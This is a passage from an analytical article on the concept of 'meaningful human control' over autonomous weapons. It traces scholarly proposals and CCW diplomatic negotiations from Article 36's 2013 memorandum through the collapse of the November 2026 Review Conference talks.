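2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, but a person can veto.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions by specifying which level is enough for a particular task, setting and type of weapon. Level 4 might be acceptable for systems that only defend against incoming objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome. Level 3 might be enough for planned targets, where a person only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the area and time were limited tightly enough that targeting decisions could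 still be reliably traced to people.

The Harpy NG operates at level 5, so this model would not allow it to choose its own radar targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini considered Brimstone's search within a box a borderline case, but opposed an exception for it. The sensor-fuzed shells mentioned in the memorandum would be allowed only if searching a small area for a short time counts as a tight enough limit.

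The model is clearer than the others because its strict default covers any weapon that nobody has discussed. Getting states to accept that default is difficult. Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that the chance to negotiate exceptions for defensive systems would reduce opposition, but a state that wants weapons like the Harpy NG would gain little from those exceptions.

### Whether the phrase is too vague

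Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase could become "an empty platitude" that only appeared to resolve anything. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, showed how widely interpretations could differ. One state might require human approval of every action, another might settle for a veto, and a third might consider the original programming sufficient. She added that more detailed definitions would not end the disagreement, because states would then argue about what counts as "sufficient information" or "proper training".

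Article 36 replied that it had deliberately left the phrase open. Moyes wrote in the 2016 Article 36 paper that the phrase had always been a way to structure the debate, and that any other adjective would be just as vague until states specified the control they wanted. He preferred "meaningful" partly because it suggests human meaning rather than something bureaucratic. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) described the term as "a placeholder".

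Crootof also saw advantages in imprecision. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle, such as the right to life, and work out its content later. Existing law prohibits weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" or cause "unnecessary suffering", and UNIDIR had observed that treaties do not define such terms.

Crootof's example of landmines also shows the drawback of relying on a general rule. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already unlawful because they were indiscriminate. The United States replied that this was not true of mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. The general rule against indiscriminate weapons did not settle the dispute, and campaigners obtained their ban through a separate treaty specifically on anti-personnel mines.

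To limit the vagueness, Crootof proposed existing humanitarian law as a floor. In this proposal, meaningful human control could add to the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution but should not weaken them. For instance, it should not lead a commander to send a piloted bomber when a precision-guided munition would put fewer civilians at risk. The floor excludes interpretations that are too strict but does less to exclude lax ones, since a state can say that programming is sufficient control and that it already obeys the law.

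The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* makes the related criticism that the requirement for information about an attack only repeats existing law. Moyes answered that existing law protects civilians only if "an attack" stays small enough for someone to judge. His reply explains why a further rule might be needed, but it does not provide one because he did not say how small an attack must be.

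### Who exercises control

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, thought people in the debate were focusing on the wrong person. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post giving her own views, she described an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot flies to the release area, where a computer suggests when to drop the satellite-guided bombs. The pilot then presses the switch, typically without seeing the compound. The pilot does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis at any stage.

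The pilot's role is uncomfortably similar to that of the person with the fire button, even though this is a routine mission with a crewed aircraft. Ekelhof concluded that control is spread across many people and stages, and that one should ask how the military organisation as a whole ensures it. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that meaningful human control was neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

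In her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff replied that Moyes's original argument never required physical control over the weapon, and that their three layers covered the wider structures through which people manage war. The 2016 paper supports her, since she and Moyes wrote there that different people would probably act at different points. Moyes separately accepted that information could come from many sources, as long as it came together somewhere for an informed judgement.

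The two accounts still conflict somewhat. Ekelhof's planners approve the compound at the "operational level", but Roff and Moyes denied that a commander at that level could exercise the required control over an attack. If their test is taken literally, an ordinary bombing raid might fail it. A more charitable reading is that they objected to general orders covering many attacks, whereas Ekelhof's planners assessed one compound. Nobody has made a comparable assessment of the radar beside the hospital. Ekelhof's case shows that the person who releases the weapon need not make the legal judgement, but somebody else in her example does.

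### Weapons already in service

Scharre objected in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (July 2014) that many uncontroversial weapons would fail ICRAC's proposed standard. He and Horowitz later illustrated the point with older weapons, noting that commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since the invention of the catapult and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They concluded that a standard hardly any weapon has ever met cannot identify what is new about autonomy.

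This objection is strong against ICRAC's wording but weaker against Article 36's. Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's requirement of "adequate" information, and Article 36 said in 2017 that the necessary control was not "absolute control". The rock is also a poor comparison for a weapon that searches for its target. A person who throws a rock has chosen the target and has only a moment before it lands, whereas a commander using a radar-hunting weapon may not have chosen a particular radar and has hours to learn of a mistake.

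Amoroso and Tamburrini also questioned how widely accepted some of these weapons are, citing the changes to Brimstone as evidence that even its users had doubts about letting it select targets. Their system of exceptions would allow defensive guns to stay in use without approving every weapon that works on similar principles.

### Target profiles and people

Article 36 later paid more attention to what sets a weapon off. In the 2017 paper, it proposed an international obligation to ensure human control, which states would apply through their national weapons reviews. Reviewers would ask what besides the intended objects might match a weapon's "target profile", the sensor data it treats as a sign of a target. A broad profile might call for tighter limits on area and time than a narrow one. States would also have to repeat the review after changes to sensors or software, or if a separate computer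 began giving targeting instructions to an armed drone previously under direct human control.

Moyes developed the idea of target profiles further in 2019. Article 36 came to support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, alongside rules to ensure meaningful human control over other systems. The ICRC called for a similar ban in 2021. Such a ban would apply however accurate the weapon was, and it would address the memorandum's question of whether mechanical decisions to kill are consistent with human dignity.

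A ban of this kind is easier to state than a threshold of control, because reviewers can check whether a target profile describes people. But it would not cover everyone a weapon might kill. A target profile for a tank does not describe its crew, and UNIDIR had already warned in 2014 that weapons aimed at objects can severely harm civilians in cities. States would still have to decide how much human control is enough for those weapons.

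## How states adopted, reworded and resisted the phrase

### The first talks

Human Rights Watch took up the phrase at the November 2013 meeting but asked for control over "targeting and kill decisions", whereas Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks. It also asked for five days of talks rather than three, and hoped for a sixth CCW protocol banning fully autonomous weapons. Governments agreed only to informal expert talks on the technology, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The mandate did not mention human control. The experts met for four days in May 2014.

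In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, Boillot (2014) repeated the memorandum's request for an account of existing weapons and also asked governments how their national policies defined human control. Few governments had an answer ready. In *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, Boulanin (2016) found that only Britain and the United States had issued official policy documents on autonomous weapons, and that these gave little detail on the legal, ethical and operational issues. In 2015 both governments described how their forces select targets and stressed that a person is accountable at each step.

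### What supporters meant by it

The phrase still spread quickly. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic counted at least nine states that mentioned human control at the 2014 meeting and at least 27 at the next one, in April 2015. These figures measure attention rather than support, since the 27 include Israel, India and France, which all had reservations. Boulanin counted 18 delegations that referred directly to "meaningful human control" in 2015: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ecuador, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

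These governments differed on what humans should control. Denmark said that "all use of force" must remain under meaningful human control. The Czech Republic applied the phrase to the decision to end somebody's life, which would leave out attacks on empty vehicles or radars. It admitted that the challenge was to establish what the phrase would entail. Norway defined autonomous weapons as those that find and attack targets without an operator intervening and "without meaningful human control". Under that definition, a government that considers its control meaningful can say that its weapon is not autonomous.

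States also differed over what should follow from the phrase. Croatia thought a ban on weapons without meaningful human control should not be "unthinkable", the Netherlands called the notion important for the discussion, and Japan wanted in-depth talks because consensus would not be easy. Nine states, among them Pakistan, Egypt and the Holy See, had called for an outright ban by November 2015. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued that a ban amounts to a requirement of meaningful human control. Most of the states using the phrase had not called for a ban, and it probably appealed to them partly because it did not commit them to one. According to Boulanin, none had proposed specific parameters or a threshold for sufficient control, which Article 36 had asked for in its memorandum.

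### Judgement instead of control

The United States already had its own standard in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department kept that standard when it revised the directive in January 2023. American diplomats told the CCW that "meaningful" was too subjective and that "control" might not fit situations where nobody can intervene directly.

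A commander can exercise judgement by deciding to launch a weapon, even if nothing can stop it afterwards. "Control" suggests a continuing power over what happens next, and Human Rights Watch and IHRC preferred it because it was more likely to ensure that people could reverse a machine's decision. The adjective "appropriate", however, is no more precise than "meaningful". Israel also favoured "appropriate human judgment" and argued that a new requirement was unnecessary because its forces already exercised such judgment during design, testing and deployment.

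France asked how anyone would put the phrase into practice and preferred to discuss how predictable a weapon was. India warned against a rush to judgement. France and Germany also wanted to separate "autonomous" weapons from merely "automated" ones. Boulanin noted that this distinction would exclude existing systems such as Brimstone and BONUS, the memorandum's own example, from the discussion. Britain defined "autonomous" even more narrowly, reserving it for systems with a human level of understanding of their situation, so governments that used this definition did not have to explain their existing weapons.

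The CCW's parties replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Two years later, the group completed a list of eleven guiding principles. These state that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. They describe the human role as "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, wording loose enough to include programming.

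The ICRC took a firmer position in May 2021. It called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones. It also called for limits on the rest, covering the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces use them. It wanted humans to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene in time.

### The rolling text

In 2023 the parties told the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, pursued this through successive drafts known as the rolling text. Supporters of a treaty could read the elements as its first draft, and opponents as voluntary guidance.

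The key phrase in the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combines the American term "judgement" with Article 36's "control", and replaces "meaningful" with "context-appropriate", which lets the required control vary with the circumstances. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair had moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Governments that thought human control merely restated existing law had reason to dislike the move.

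The December draft also dealt with the standard British ministers had offered in 2013, when they said a person always set the parameters. Under the draft, a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator's intervention counts as autonomous even if an operator has set the target parameters. This definition would seem to include sensor-fuzed shells.

By August 2026 the draft report had dropped "context-appropriate" and called for "human judgement and control". The Group met from 31 August to 4 September to finish it. During the session the chair proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment".

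### Why the word order mattered

Delegates argued for much of an afternoon over the difference between "human judgement and control" and "control and human judgment". "Human" naturally covers both nouns in the first phrase but only "judgment" in the second, so the control might belong to something other than a person. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the argument.

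Pakistan's delegate objected to plain "control" because only people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and the word alone could suggest a machine controlling itself. He also wanted judgement to come first, because people must judge what the law requires before they can use control to carry it out. Norway already considered "human judgement and control" a major concession, and feared that putting control first would obscure the human role just as armed forces were delegating more tasks to machines. It wanted people to interpret the law, apply it to the facts and then be able to direct and limit the weapon accordingly. Norway would still accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs preserved those points. Belgium recalled that it and others had originally asked for meaningful human control.

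Israel supported the reversal because the older phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people would continue to control a weapon while it operated. In its view, people could exercise judgement through design, operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain argued that human control is only one of several kinds of control that armed forces use to comply with the law, and that the essential thing is for people to make the legal judgements.

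Pakistan had reason to worry. Finland argued that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, and added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could still abort it. That may well spare civilians, but the memorandum was about whether people have control, and in Finland's example the machine acts after people have lost control.

### Judging once or judging again

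States objected to the chair's sentence explaining the phrase at least as much as to the phrase itself. The sentence allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan feared that a commander could meet this condition with a prediction made in good faith, whether or not he could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway objected that a decision before activation would not always be enough, because the law requires constant care and people may have to reassess an attack when circumstances change.

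Ireland proposed that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that in air defence, threats may arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully, and that requiring constant control would contradict the idea of autonomy. Norway answered that the wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply their judgement to the weapon at any moment when the law calls for it.

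Norway's answer deals with most of Singapore's objection. Circumstances have little time to change when a gun fires at a missile within seconds, but a munition may circle for hours in search of a radar, and its user may learn of a nearby hospital long before it strikes. The remaining problem is practical, because the user needs a link that works when an enemy is jamming it. The United States offered wording on this problem, under which forces would, "to the extent feasible", take measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or to monitor and intervene.

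Israel went further and objected to the determination itself. It thought the chair's sentence might require a person to decide on each specific use, which in its view humanitarian law does not demand. It wanted the text to specify the lawful result and leave open how armed forces reach it. This was the clearest rejection of Article 36's central demand, because control over individual attacks is hard to imagine if nobody has to decide on each one.

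The ICRC took a position between these two. It said that existing law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Users must therefore be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This view keeps Article 36's focus on the attack while accepting that a commander may exercise control in advance, as with a sensor-fuzed shell, provided the commander can foresee the effects.

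### Limits on targets, area and time

The measures attached to the phrase are the part of the drafts that most resembles the memorandum.

| | Memorandum, 2013 | Draft of December 2025 | Chair's proposal at the September 2026 session |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | A tight target description | Limits on types of target, and use only against military objects | Limits on types of target |
| **Area** | Small and fixed | Limits on geographical scope, and a defined perimeter | Limits on geographical scope |
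| **Time** | Short | Limits on duration | Limits on duration |
| **Number of attacks** | Human control over each | Limits on engagements without further human action | No separate limit |

The drafts turn the memorandum's advice into a list that governments can negotiate over, but as the ICRC pointed out, they set no numerical limit on area or time. A commander could choose a day-long search of 100 square kilometres and still claim to have limited both. The December draft would also ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. How much this restricts depends on how confident a commander must be of anticipating and limiting those effects.

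The limit on the number of engagements comes closest to control over individual attacks, because a weapon that reaches the limit would have to wait for a person. The chair's proposal left it out, and Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit restored. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" covered the idea but thought the specific limit gave more practical guidance.

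The draft no longer included the restriction to military objects. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the Group to restore it as a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, and to add a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

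Governments also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC insisted that every autonomous weapon requires all of them, though the details will vary. Canada and Israel regarded them as options to choose from according to the circumstances. The United States thought three things were always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures to limit civilian harm. China favoured keeping "human control" at the centre of the text but objected to the limits on scale, duration and area as too restrictive, although Article 36 thought those limits made human control possible.

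### The last day and the adopted report

At the United Nations meeting on 4 September, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on the purpose its designers built it for. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people specify only a class of targets and the weapon selects among them. He distinguished this from cases where the attackers have themselves identified a specific group, such as a particular formation. It is not obvious how this distinction applies to a shell fired at a known column of tanks, since the shell can also select among vehicles its crew has never seen.

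Turkey then put on record its reading that "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control. It also said that the Group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The chair stopped the clock, and the delegates adopted the report by consensus that night. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128.

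The new word order was still in place when the chair presented the report the following week. He described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, together with measures for exercising them. There is also a transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair called the result monumental. Austria's delegate was less pleased. He said that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, but he didn't name the paragraphs or the delegations.

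The South Korean magazine 한겨레21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reported that wording on human control and protection had been dropped. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, judged that the text defined autonomous weapons but weakened control over them. The campaign group Human Rights Watch was less critical in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which faulted the report for not reflecting all the Group's progress but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

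### The Review Conference of November 2026

In September 2025, 42 states called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of talks in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, adds that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject the following week.

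The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC still used the older phrase, urging states on 18 November to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force".

In September, Russia had called human control an important element in complying with the law, but it wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods, and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia thus endorsed human control but declined to discuss its content, thirteen years after Article 36 asked states to say what makes control meaningful.

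The talks ran through the last night and broke down just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text. According to the Guardian, they agreed instead "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Governments that "elaborate" an instrument may end up with a political declaration, and the consensus rule still lets any one of them block a treaty.

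### Weapons already in use

In 2013 Article 36 believed that no state had yet deployed a fully autonomous weapon. Panama's delegate told the Group in September 2026 that states were now using autonomous weapons, although the Group had begun its work as a preventive measure. AFP reported the same week that countries were already using weapons that can select targets and apply force without human intervention.

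A Reuters report from March 2026, carried by ThePrint, refers more cautiously to AI-assisted "semi-autonomous" weapons in the wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. That label does not show whether a person or a machine chose the target in a given strike, so it cannot be used to work out how many people, if any, autonomous weapons have killed.
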